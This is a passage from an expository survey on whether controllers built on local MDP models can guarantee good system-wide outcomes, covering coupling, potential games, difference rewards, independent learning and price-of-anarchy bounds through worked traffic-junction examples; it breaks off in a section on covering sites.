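# Can controllers built on local MDP models guarantee good system-wide outcomes?

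## Local models, interacting agents and what a guarantee can mean

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. Engineers use MDPs to design controllers for traffic signals, batteries, radio transmitters and warehouse robots. The systems containing these devices are often too large for a single model, so engineers commonly give each controller an MDP of only its own part, such as one junction, one building or one robot's area of floor. The controllers then run side by side, although each one's model leaves out most of the system. Under what conditions can a designer still guarantee an acceptable result for the whole system?

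One reason to work locally is the number of joint states. Twenty junctions with ten possible queue lengths each together have 10²⁰, and no computer can store a table with an entry for every one. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) give another reason in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*. Even if someone computed the best rule for choosing every device's action from the state of the entire network, the devices would usually lack the communication to follow it. A controller therefore tends to follow a local policy, a rule for choosing its action from what it can itself observe.

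### From one agent to many

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that state s′ comes next. For a traffic signal, the state might be the length of each queue, the action a choice of green phase, and the reward the number of cars that get through. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state.

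A policy π assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Its value from a starting state s is the expected total of the rewards it earns, with later rewards weighted less:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], where s₀ = s.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its undiscounted value. Some of the work below uses a fixed number of steps or a long-run average instead of discounting. For one agent in a finite MDP, an optimal policy exists and standard methods find it. Local design starts from that guarantee, but problems arise when there is a second agent.

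A Markov game is an MDP with several agents. Lloyd Shapley studied these games in 1953 as stochastic games. The next state depends on the agents' joint action, so the transition rule becomes P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ). Each agent i has its own reward rᵢ, which may also depend on the joint action. The designer cares about welfare, which is measured for the whole system and is often the sum of the agents' rewards.

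In a road network, though, a junction across town has no immediate effect on this one. The networked MDP of Qu and colleagues captures that. Each agent has its own state, and its next state depends on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours:

P(s′ | s, a) = P(s₁′ | neighbourhood of 1, a₁) × … × P(sₙ′ | neighbourhood of n, aₙ).

One of their examples is an epidemic. A healthy node stays healthy for another step with probability (1 − β)ᵏ, where k is the number of infected neighbours and β is a transmission rate that the node can lower by paying for control measures. With β at 0.2, this probability is 1 for a node with no infected neighbours and 0.51 for a node with three. A model of that node alone does not include k, so it cannot distinguish these two cases.

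### How agents become coupled

In the epidemic, agents are coupled through transitions, meaning that one agent's state or action changes the probabilities of another's next state. The same paper gives a wireless example, in which two users who transmit to the same access point at the same time both fail, and a traffic example, in which cars leaving one road link arrive on the next.

Agents can also be coupled through rewards while their transitions stay separate. *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) studies this case, with mobile robots and sensors among the applications. Each robot's movement depends only on its own position and motor commands, but its reward for covering a spot depends on whether another robot already covers it. A local MDP therefore predicts the robot's movements correctly whatever the others do, and errs only about the rewards for those movements.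 This simplifies the problem considerably, and several of the stronger theorems depend on it.

A shared constraint can couple agents whose transitions and rewards are separate. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) models buildings with solar panels and batteries. Each building pays for its own electricity and no building affects another's battery, but their combined draw on the grid must stay below a cap on average. The usual approach is to add a price λ on grid use to each building's costs. For any given λ, the problem splits into separate MDPs, one per building, and at the right λ the separate solutions together respect the cap. But no building can work out the right λ from its own data, because it depends on what all the others consume. In the paper's method, each building keeps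 its own copy of λ, raises it when its consumption exceeds an equal share of the cap, and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' copies.

Some constraints apply to indivisible resources rather than to an average. In *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2014), agents with independent transitions compete for a fixed number of copies of each resource, and an agent without the right resource cannot take certain actions. Agents can also be coupled in more than one way at once. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) studies constrained Markov games, in which all the agents affect a shared environment and also face joint limits, such as a limit on average delay in a wireless network.

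### Why a local model is conditional

Take a junction that receives traffic from one neighbour. In any period it overflows with probability 0.1 if the neighbour holds its traffic and 0.6 if the neighbour releases it. An engineer who models the junction alone has no variable for the neighbour's choice, and estimates a single overflow probability from data. If the neighbour released traffic 20 per cent of the time while the data came in, the estimate settles at

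0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20.

The neighbour's controller is later re-optimised on its own local model, and afterwards it releases traffic 80 per cent of the time. The true figure is now

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50.

The measurements were correct, and the road and the probabilities 0.1 and 0.6 have not changed. More data from the first period would only have made the estimate of 0.20 more precise.

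The error matters when a decision depends on it. Suppose an overflow carries a penalty of 10, and the junction can prevent one for a period by running an extended green phase, which carries a penalty of 3. If the probability of overflow is 0.20, the expected penalty from overflow is 2, so the optimal policy leaves the extended phase off. If the probability is 0.50, the expected penalty is 5, and the same policy does worse than running the extended phase by 2 in every period. If the junction's controller then adapts and runs the extended phase, it pushes more traffic towards the next junction, whose model predates the change.

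*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) describes the general case. If every agent except i follows a fixed policy, averaging the transition probabilities and rewards over those agents' actions gives an ordinary MDP for agent i, called its "averaged" MDP. The whole single-agent theory applies to this MDP, but it is well defined only while the other policies stay fixed. The junction's 0.20 and 0.50 belong to different averaged MDPs.

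How wrong can an outdated local model be? Suau, He and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems*, bound the damage. Their local simulators of single junctions include a learned predictor of the traffic that arrives from outside, and the predictor goes stale when the other controllers change. Let ξ bound the difference between the old and new predictions, summed over the possible influences. With R as the largest reward in absolute size and h steps remaining, the value of any given policy in the two models differs by at most

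R × h(h + 1)/2 × ξ.

The junction's neighbour changed two probabilities by 0.6 each, so ξ is 1.2. Over ten steps, the bound is 66R. Total rewards over those steps can never differ by more than 20R, so the bound is true but useless for a shift of this size. It would fall to R only if the neighbour's release rate changed by less than one percentage point. However, a companion result shows that the old model still yields the right policy if the best action beats the runner-up by more than twice the error in value.

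The same paper's experiments suggest that some systems tolerate stale models much better than others. In a simulated network of 25 junctions, the predictors needed retraining at least once every million steps of a four-million-step run. In a warehouse with 25 robots, one round of training at the start was enough, and retraining every 100,000 steps made the robots perform worse. Suau and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong but steady model is easier to learn from than an accurate one that keeps changing. Even a controller that learned well from a stale model still has to run among neighbours that may not behave as the model predicts.

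### When the local process stops being Markov

So far the neighbour's release has been an independent coin toss in each period, but real neighbours have queues and signal cycles. Suppose the neighbour stays in its current mode, holding or releasing, with probability 0.9 from one period to the next, that the two modes are equally common in the long run, and that the junction's controller cannot observe the mode. The junction has just overflowed. The chance of another overflow is about 0.53 if it also overflowed in the period before, and about 0.45 if it did not. The junction's own condition is the same in both cases, but the forecasts differ because the earlier overflow is evidence about the neighbour's hidden mode. This violates the Markov assumption, even though the two junctions together form a Markov process.

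Local transitions are not well defined once the outside factors are removed, as *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (2020) notes. In *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) solve this problem exactly by adding to the agent's local state whatever part of its local history helps to predict the outside influences. They prove that an agent that plans with the resulting model finds an exact best response to the other agents. In their running example, two robots search a house for a lost object. The second robot cannot observe where the first one is, but it can infer something about where the first has been from the object's possible locations and the fact that nobody has found it yet. The second robot's model must therefore include this information.

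How much an agent has to remember depends on the problem. In another example from Oliehoek and colleagues, a satellite may send a route plan to a rover on Mars, and the rover only needs to remember whether and when the plan arrived. In general, the history can be long and the required probabilities very hard to compute, as they acknowledge. The method also takes the other agents' policies as given, so it deals with hidden state but not with the first problem in the junction example.

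When neighbours learn, they cause a similar breakdown, because the agent cannot see what they have learned so far. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* gives formal conditions under which this happens to agents that learn without communicating.

A policy can also score well but depend on particular partners. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) trained four agents on a game that rewards each for predicting the others' actions. An agent could observe only its two neighbours' previous moves. All versions scored between 8.9 and 10.0, even "blind" agents that received no observations, because the agents had settled into fixed habits that made them easy to predict. When the experimenters replaced two of the four with partners that followed fixed rules, scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8. Agents with memory could learn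 to track such partners if they trained alongside them from the start, but training with each other had not required this skill.

### What a guarantee can promise

The strongest welfare guarantee a designer could hope to prove for the joint policy the controllers settle on is that it is the team optimum, the joint policy with the highest welfare in the allowed class. If each controller in that class bases its actions only on its own queue, a central controller with information about the whole network might do far better than the team optimum. A weaker and often more realistic guarantee is that welfare is at least some fraction of the team optimum, such as half. Bounds of this kind usually concern the price of anarchy, the ratio of welfare at the worst equilibrium to welfare at the optimum.

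A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The definition does not require high welfare. Suppose two junctions each receive a reward of 10 if both run long signal cycles, 1 if both run short ones, and 0 if their cycles differ. Both running short cycles is an equilibrium, because a junction that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Welfare is then a tenth of the optimum, and it would be a thousandth if the 10 were 1,000. The two junctions always receive the same reward, so a conflict of interest cannot explain the loss. Zhang and colleagues note that, in general, an equilibrium reflects only what is rational for each agent and may serve the system poorly.

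When interests conflict, the team optimum may not be an equilibrium. Suppose two junctions each earn 3 if both hold their traffic and 1 if both release it. If only one releases, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Welfare is highest, at 6, when both hold. But each junction earns more by releasing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to release, which gives a welfare of 2. The order given here therefore ranks the promises by how much we can learn from them about welfare, and one promise does not always imply the next.

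A stationary point is a still weaker guarantee. It is a joint policy at which every agent's policy gradient is zero, or at least no small permitted change in one agent's policy improves that agent's value to first order. Learning algorithms that follow gradients stop at such points, some of which are poor even for a single agent. For example, suppose a traffic signal sends all cars down a main road for a reward of 1. Sending them down a side road would give a reward of 10 with a long green phase there, but 0 with the short one in the current policy. Diverting a few cars lowers the reward, and lengthening the side road's green phase changes nothing while no cars arrive, so the reward can rise only if both change at once.

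*Gradient play in stochastic games* shows when this cannot happen. The stationary points are exactly the Nash equilibria if all agents observe the same state, their policies can freely set the probability of each action in each state, and every state occurs with positive probability under every joint policy. With one agent, the same argument proves that a stationary point is globally optimal. With several, the argument applies to each agent with the others' policies held fixed, so it proves only that no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. The two junctions stuck on short cycles are at such an equilibrium, and gradient learning that begins close enough to an equilibrium like theirs will even converge to it. For networked MDPs with local policies, Qu and colleagues prove a still weaker guarantee, that their algorithm gets close to a stationary point.

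Many designers care less about a total than about preventing a particular event, such as two vehicles colliding. Such a safety property may hold on every possible run or only with a stated probability. Temporal properties also cover order and timing, such as a requirement that a robot reach its charging point within 50 steps. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) seeks local controllers that together satisfy every component's requirement with at least a chosen probability. It treats each component's neighbours as opponents that may do the worst their stated contracts allow, which gives a lower bound on that probability for the whole network.

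A high probability of success at each junction does not guarantee a high probability across the whole system. Suppose that each of 100 junctions avoids overflow for a day with probability 0.99. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 avoid it is about 37 per cent. If we don't know how the failures are related, that chance could be as low as zero. A limit that holds on average, like the buildings' cap on grid use, is a different kind of guarantee, because it allows violations at any given moment as long as the average stays within the limit.

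A system can also be safe without serving its users, so checking safety alone does not show that it works well. A junction with every light on red has no collisions, but no traffic gets through. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues found a less obvious case in their grid simulation, with the cap at 27 per cent of peak demand. When the buildings did not exchange their values of λ, they kept within the cap by putting off their own demand indefinitely. With the exchange, the same trained policies met both the cap and the demand, at a cost within 0.2 per cent of a centralised solution.

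Evidence for and against such guarantees comes in several forms. A theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, but those assumptions may be impossible to check on a real network. A single counterexample disproves a general claim without showing how often the problem occurs, while hardness results concern problems that no efficient method can solve in every case. Compositional proofs derive a claim about the whole system from checks on its parts, and run-time enforcement blocks dangerous actions as they come up; both deal mainly with safety. Simulations let researchers change one controller and rerun the same day's traffic. Deployed systems rarely allow that, but they include the neighbours that nobody thought to model.

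## Theorems on reward design: when an agent's gain is the system's gain

The simplest way to keep controllers from working against each other is to give them all the same reward. If every junction's reward is the welfare of the whole network, a junction that raises its own value by changing its policy raises the network's value by exactly as much. A joint policy that maximizes the network's value is then a Nash equilibrium, because no junction can raise that value further by changing its own policy.

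However, identical rewards make it hard for an agent to learn the effect of its own actions. In a network of 100 junctions, the total depends on 99 other controllers, so when it falls, a controller learns little about whether its own green phase was the cause. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) call this the credit assignment problem in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* and note that it can lead to poor policies even with a few agents. Someone also has to measure the total and send it to every junction. A designer may therefore want to give the agents different rewards while keeping the alignment that a common reward provides.

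### Potential functions

Suppose first that each agent acts only once and there are no states. The agents play a potential game if there is a single function φ of the joint action such that

rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every pair of its actions aᵢ and aᵢ′, and every combination a₋ᵢ of the others' actions. Rewards may differ between agents, but when one agent alone changes its action, its reward and φ change by the same amount. With identical rewards, the common reward itself serves as φ.

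The potential function φ need not equal welfare, so agents can all act to increase φ and still reach the worst outcome for the system. In the earlier example, each of the two junctions earns exactly 1 more by releasing its traffic, whatever the other does, so the number of junctions that release is a potential function. It is highest when both release, but welfare is then 2, the lowest of any outcome.

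To extend the definition to Markov games, Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, replace actions with policies and rewards with long-run values. In a Markov potential game there is a function Φ such that

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent, every starting state s and all policies. Equivalently, each agent's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the other agents' policies. Any joint policy that maximises Φ is a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that could raise its own value by changing alone would raise Φ too. Leonardos and colleagues also prove that every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises.

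### Why checking each state is not enough

Leonardos and colleagues show that designers can't reliably identify a Markov potential game by checking whether the immediate rewards in each state define a one-shot potential game. This check can accept games that are not Markov potential games and reject games that are.

In one of their examples, agent A earns 2 in every period the system spends in state 0, and agent B earns 2 in every period it spends in state 1. Immediate rewards do not depend on the actions, so each state is trivially a potential game. But the actions determine the next state. The system stays where it is if the agents choose the same action and switches if they choose different ones. The agents therefore conflict only over where the system goes next. In state 0, for example, A wants the actions to match and B wants them to differ. For any pair of fixed actions, one agent gains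 by changing its own, so there is no equilibrium without randomisation and the game cannot be a Markov potential game.

Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain a zero-sum state, where one agent's immediate gain is the other's loss. If each agent receives in the next period what the other received in that state, multiplied by 1/γ to cancel the discounting, both collect the same discounted total over the two periods. The whole game is then a Markov potential game, provided that the rest of it is a potential game and the agents' actions do not affect how often play returns to the zero-sum state.

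A game can lack an exact potential even when its agents agree about which state to reach. In a third example, two agents both benefit from coordinating, and play stays in the rewarding state only while both choose a particular action. Part of each agent's immediate reward there depends only on the other's action. In a one-shot game, that part would not prevent an exact potential, because the agent could not affect it. Here the agent's own policy affects how long play stays in the state, and so how many times the agent collects that part. The game does have a weaker, ordinal potential, a function that rises whenever an agent's own value rises, but not necessarily by the same amount.

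A state-by-state check works if the agents' actions don't affect the transitions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the standard sufficient conditions. The condition is a severe restriction for a traffic network, since signals are meant to change the queues. Giving all agents identical rewards is also sufficient, whatever the transitions.

### Difference rewards

Designers who can choose the rewards do not have to hope for a potential. They can start from welfare W and give each agent the difference reward

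Dᵢ(a) = W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − W(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where cᵢ is a fixed default action. If agent i switches from aᵢ to aᵢ′ while the others keep their actions, the subtracted term stays the same because it does not contain agent i's action. It cancels:

Dᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = W(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

This is the definition of a potential game, with welfare as the potential. In the two-junction example, welfare is 6 if both hold, 4 if one releases and 2 if both release. With holding as the default, a junction receives 0 for holding and −2 for releasing, whatever the other does. Both now hold, which is the only equilibrium and the team optimum.

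The subtraction also helps with credit assignment. If welfare is the sum of delays across 100 junctions, and one junction's action affects delays only at itself and the next junction, the other 98 terms appear in both parts of the difference and cancel. The junction's reward then contains much less noise from elsewhere and can be computed from local data. But difference rewards do not remove every bad equilibrium. If two junctions that already share a reward are stuck on short signal cycles, moving to difference rewards does not free them, because each still loses by changing its cycle alone.

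### Where the subtraction fails

The derivation assumed a single decision. In a Markov game, the obvious extension is to compute a difference reward in every period and add these up:

Σ γᵗ W(sₜ, aᵢ,ₜ, a₋ᵢ,ₜ) − Σ γᵗ W(sₜ, cᵢ, a₋ᵢ,ₜ).

The second sum no longer contains agent i's current action, but it contains the state sₜ, which agent i's earlier actions may have changed.

Suppose an upstream junction's only decision that matters is whether to release or hold its traffic in the first period. Releasing adds 2 to welfare immediately, but the cars jam the next junction and welfare in the second period is 0. Holding adds nothing in the first period, and welfare in the second is 10. The junction's difference reward in the first period is 2 for releasing and 0 for holding. In the second period it is 0 in both cases, because it is calculated with the traffic at the start of that period, jammed or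 clear, taken as given. The junction therefore gets more reward for releasing, although total welfare is 2 if it releases and 10 if it holds.

*Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) gives the general form of a difference objective, in which the designer replaces the variables an agent controls and leaves all the others unchanged. The upstream junction partly controls its neighbour's later queue, so a comparison that leaves this queue unchanged rewards the junction for the traffic it moved without penalizing it for the jam it caused.

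This problem undermines the convergence proof that Castellini and colleagues published for their algorithm. In every period, each agent subtracts the average welfare over the actions it might have taken under its current policy. They argue that subtracting the sum of these terms leaves the expected direction of learning unchanged, and conclude that the algorithm converges to a local optimum of the shared reward. They treat the sum as independent of the agent's current action, but it includes terms from later states, which that action can alter. In the two-period example, their update pushes the junction towards releasing. The method outperformed the alternatives in their experiments, especially with more agents, so the bias may be mild in some systems. But the proof does not cover systems in which agents affect each other's future.

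One remedy is to compare whole trajectories by subtracting the welfare of a complete run in which agent i follows a default policy from the start and the others keep their own policies. This term does not depend on agent i's policy, so the result is a Markov potential game with long-run welfare as its potential. In the example, releasing now earns 2 − 10 = −8 and holding earns 0. However, the designer needs a model or simulator of the entire system to compute the subtracted term.

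COMA, an algorithm that Castellini and colleagues use for comparison, takes a related approach. It compares the long-run value of the chosen action with the average long-run value of the agent's alternatives in the same state. Those values already include the effect on the neighbour's queue. But COMA must learn a value for every joint action, which becomes difficult with more than a few agents.

Subtracting period by period is also valid in some systems with decoupled dynamics, where each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. For this to work, the designer must remove the agent's state as well as its action from the comparison, because its current state depends on its earlier choices. The other agents must also choose their actions using only their own states. If robots respond to each other's positions, one robot's movements change the others' behaviour even though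 the dynamics are decoupled.

The last condition is easy to miss. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (Fox, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) presents a routing game as an example of a Markov potential game. Agents move through a road network and incur a cost that depends on how many use the same road. The proposed potential adds up c(1) + c(2) + … + c(l) for each road, where l is the number of agents using it and c(k) is the cost when k agents use it. The calculation holds the other agents' use of each road fixed when one agent changes its route, but the policies in the paper can depend on everyone's position. Suppose agent 2 takes a road that costs 5 if agent 1 has gone north and a road that costs 1 otherwise, while agent 1's own cost is the same either way and the two never share a road. Going north then raises the proposed potential by 4 without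 changing agent 1's cost.

No other function would work here either. Agent 1 is indifferent between its routes, so Φ cannot depend on which one it takes. But agent 2 could save 4 by always taking the cheap road if agent 1 goes north, and would save nothing if agent 1 does not, so Φ would have to depend on agent 1's route. The routing game is a Markov potential game if each agent chooses its roads without regard to where the others are.

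### What independent learners reach

Agents can learn without coordinating if their game has a potential, Φ. In independent policy gradient, all agents repeatedly and simultaneously adjust their action probabilities, each in the direction that most improves its own value. In most games this process may never converge. In a Markov potential game, however, an agent's value and Φ have the same gradient with respect to that agent's policy, so the agents' updates together form one step of gradient ascent on Φ, without any agent having access to Φ.

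The rest of the proof by Leonardos and colleagues follows from this equality. If the steps are small enough, each one raises Φ. Φ has an upper limit, so the increases must eventually become small, and this means the joint policy is near a stationary point. As with the exact stationary points discussed earlier, no agent can then gain much by changing only its own policy.

The bound on the number of steps needed to reach an ε-equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy, grows as 1/ε² if agents know their gradients exactly and as 1/ε⁶ if they estimate them from sampled runs. The bound with exact gradients contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is 10¹⁰ at γ = 0.99, so it is of little use for predicting training time. It guarantees only that at least one of the joint policies reached along the way is an ε-equilibrium, not necessarily the last one.

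Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) improved these rates in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* by changing the update so that agents learn faster in rarely visited states. With exact gradients, their bound still grows as 1/ε², but it no longer depends explicitly on the number of states. With sampled runs, the bound grows as 1/ε⁵, even in very large state spaces, if each agent's averaged action values are linear in known features.

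Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient so that an agent can still move quickly when an action it should take has a low probability. The agent multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with that action's advantage over its current policy. Fox and colleagues prove that with small fixed steps the joint policy itself converges to a Nash equilibrium, but they give no rate. In *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove that the average gain available to any agent falls below ε after a number of steps that grows only as 1/ε. Their result requires exact policy evaluation, stationary points that are isolated from each other, and a clear gap in the limit between each agent's best and second-best actions, which they acknowledge some games lack. Their bound also contains a constant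 that depends on the starting policies and can make convergence arbitrarily slow.

*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) requires the least information. Each agent sees one realised cost per period and updates its policy only in the system's current state, with no resets. Apart from fixed error terms, the average gain available to an agent after T periods shrinks roughly as T^(−2/15), so halving it takes about 180 times as many periods. If the agents hold their policies fixed while they collect data, the exponent improves to −1/4 and the factor falls to 16.

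All of these results let agents ignore each other's actions and rewards, but require them to observe the state of the whole system. A junction that observes only its own queue does not meet this requirement. If its game has a potential, gradient ascent still increases Φ, but a stationary point need not be an equilibrium, because with hidden states the junction no longer faces an ordinary MDP when the others' policies are fixed. The guarantee is then only the weaker one that Qu and colleagues proved for networked MDPs.

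*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) deals with hidden states when the dynamics and observations are decoupled. In the method Etesami describes, each agent uses a finite window of its recent history in place of the state. The resulting game is close to a potential game, and the agents can find an approximate equilibrium without communicating. The method requires observations to lose relevance over time, and the amount of data it needs grows faster than any polynomial.

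None of these algorithms is guaranteed to reach the team optimum. Leonardos and colleagues say that theirs may stop at a stationary point below the maximum of Φ. Even when agents share a reward, learning can settle on a poor equilibrium like that of the two junctions on short cycles. With difference rewards over whole trajectories, Φ is welfare, so learning at least pushes welfare upwards. If the designer did not choose the rewards, even the maximum of Φ may be a poor outcome, as it was for the two junctions that both released. Price-of-anarchy theorems address how much welfare the worst equilibrium can lose.

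### Games that are almost potential games

Exact potentials are rare in systems that engineers did not design to have them. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, therefore look for an approximate potential, a function Φ such that whenever one agent alone changes its policy, the change in that agent's value differs from the change in Φ by at most α. A joint policy that maximises Φ is then an α-equilibrium. When α = 0, the game is a Markov potential game.

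Guo and colleagues prove that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions qualifies for some α. However, if costs lie between 0 and 1, no agent's value can change by more than 1/(1 − γ), so even a constant function qualifies with α = 1/(1 − γ), as Etesami points out. A constant function is at its maximum everywhere, so the theorem then guarantees only that no agent can gain more than the largest possible gain. At γ = 0.99 this bound is 100, although the cost in any one period is at most 1. The framework is informative only when α is much smaller than the gains at stake.

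Guo and colleagues compute an upper bound on α with a linear programme that searches for a per-period function φ(s, a) whose discounted total tracks every agent's incentives as closely as possible. The programme has one unknown for each joint state and action, plus one for the error. It has infinitely many constraints, because the error bound must hold for all policies. If the smallest possible error is zero, the discounted total of φ is an exact potential. But for 20 junctions with ten queue lengths and two actions each, the programme would have more than 10²⁶ unknowns. With enough computing power to solve it, a designer could probably model the whole system directly and would not need local models.

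For large systems, a designer has to bound α from the structure of the game. Guo and colleagues show that α is at most 2κ/(1 − γ)² when each agent's reward is a common reward plus a private term of size at most κ. A direct argument gives a tighter bound. If Φ is the long-run value of the common reward, the error is the change in the discounted total of the private terms, which is at most 2κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.2 instead of 2. Controllers that mostly share a goal therefore play a game close to a potential game, whatever the transitions.

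For one-shot games with smooth rewards and continuous actions, Rokade, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Network Games*, give a formula:

α = (d²/2) × maxᵢ Σⱼ | ∂²uᵢ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ − ∂²uⱼ/∂aⱼ∂aᵢ |,

where uᵢ is agent i's reward, d is the width of the widest action range, and the maximum also runs over all joint actions. The formula measures asymmetry. If agent j's action changes agent i's incentives exactly as much as agent i's changes agent j's, the pair contributes nothing. In an example with four agents who influence each other almost equally, α is 0.33 and the largest possible reward is 3.30. One-way influence contributes in full. A junction upstream affects the next one far more than the next one affects it, at least until a queue spills back, so traffic may be a poor fit. Rokade and colleagues also show that slightly modified gradient learning reaches a 2α-equilibrium if each agent's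 reward is concave in its own action.

Adding agents does not necessarily remove the error. In the congestion games of Guo and colleagues, agents share resources, and the total load on each resource affects the next state. Their bound on α falls as 1/N with N agents, but each agent carries 1/N of the traffic and its payoff is scaled down by the same factor, so the bound does not shrink relative to what an agent can earn. Their learning guarantee also contains the term N²α, which still grows with N if α falls only as 1/N. In *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games*, Guo, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove that, for a class of continuous-time games, α vanishes as the population grows exactly when the costs satisfy the standard condition for a potential in an infinite population.

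Transport researchers have run into the same obstacle. In *Markov Population Potential Game*, Liu, Zhang and Yao (2026) model large populations of travellers and derive separate conditions on rewards and transitions that together guarantee that a potential function exists. They report that the reward condition often holds in transport but the transition condition generally does not. When only the reward condition holds, their optimisation still yields an approximate equilibrium, and they bound the error both before and after solving the problem. Their definition of an approximate equilibrium compares only the actions that travellers use, so by itself it does not rule out a better route that nobody takes.

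The error is small when no agent's choices have much effect on how the shared state evolves. Etesami studies job owners who send work to machines whose speeds change at random. Each machine's state evolves separately and depends on the load only through a coupling parameter δ. As δ approaches zero, the part of the error that more learning cannot remove also approaches zero, and the owners can learn a stable way to divide the work using only the machines' states and their own delays.

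## Theorems on the worst equilibrium: how much welfare can be lost

Controllers in a potential game can learn their way to an equilibrium without coordinating. But many games have several equilibria, and a designer can rarely predict which one the controllers will settle on. Price-of-anarchy theorems avoid the prediction by bounding the worst case:

price of anarchy = welfare at the worst Nash equilibrium / welfare at the team optimum.

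Some authors invert this ratio. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) divides the optimal welfare by the welfare at the worst equilibrium, so a guarantee of 1/2 appears as 2 and smaller numbers are better. The usual ratio for costs, the cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, is also at least 1.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through Pigou's network, a classic example with costs. Drivers choose between two roads. One always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers on it. The second road is faster whenever x is below 1, so everyone takes it and every trip lasts an hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average trip would last ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75 hours. The price of anarchy is 1/0.75, or 4/3.

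### The smoothness condition

*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) points out that computing the ratio directly requires finding both the team optimum and the worst equilibrium, which is intractable in general. Smoothness, a condition that the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden formalised, gives a bound on the ratio without requiring us to find either.

Take a one-shot game and any two joint actions, a and a*. Let each agent in turn switch from its action in a to its action in a*, while the others stay at a. In the generalised form that Chandan and colleagues introduced, the game is smooth with constants λ > 0 and μ ≥ 0 if, for every such pair,

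Σᵢ [ rᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(a) ] ≥ λ W(a*) − (1 + μ) W(a).

The left side adds up what the agents would gain from these separate switches. If a is an equilibrium, nobody gains, so the left side is at most zero and

W(a) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) × W(a*).

When a* is the team optimum, this bounds the price of anarchy. The condition requires that whenever another joint action would give much higher welfare, at least one agent gains by switching to its part of that joint action.

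Zhang and colleagues extend this argument to Markov games with decoupled dynamics, in which each agent's policy uses only its own state. If the inequality holds for the immediate rewards at every time step, with each agent switching its state as well as its action, the price of anarchy of the whole game is at least λ/(1 + μ).

The proof starts from an equilibrium π and the team optimum π*. No agent gains by switching alone to its policy in π*, so the sum of these gains over all agents is at most zero. The proof then compares two independent runs of the system, one in which every agent follows π and one in which every agent follows π*. If agent i alone switches, its own states and actions have the same distribution as in the π* run, and everyone else's have the same distribution as in the π run. The summed gains therefore equal the expected left side of the smoothness inequality, applied to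 the two runs at each step and added over time. By smoothness, this total is at least λW(π*) − (1 + μ)W(π). Since it is also at most zero, the bound follows.

The proof requires decoupling at the step where it combines the two runs. If one junction's releases fill the next junction's queue, changing the policy at the first can put the second into states that occur in neither run. The proof requires local policies for the same reason.

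The argument also covers the approximate equilibria that learning algorithms usually reach. If what each agent could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs adds up to at most ε across all agents, guaranteed welfare falls by ε/(1 + μ).

### Covering sites

How much a designer can guarantee depends on the rewards. Suppose two robots each choose between site X, worth 2, and site Y, worth 1. Welfare is the total value of the sites they cover, so a second robot at the same site adds nothing. The maximum welfare is 3, with one robot at each site.

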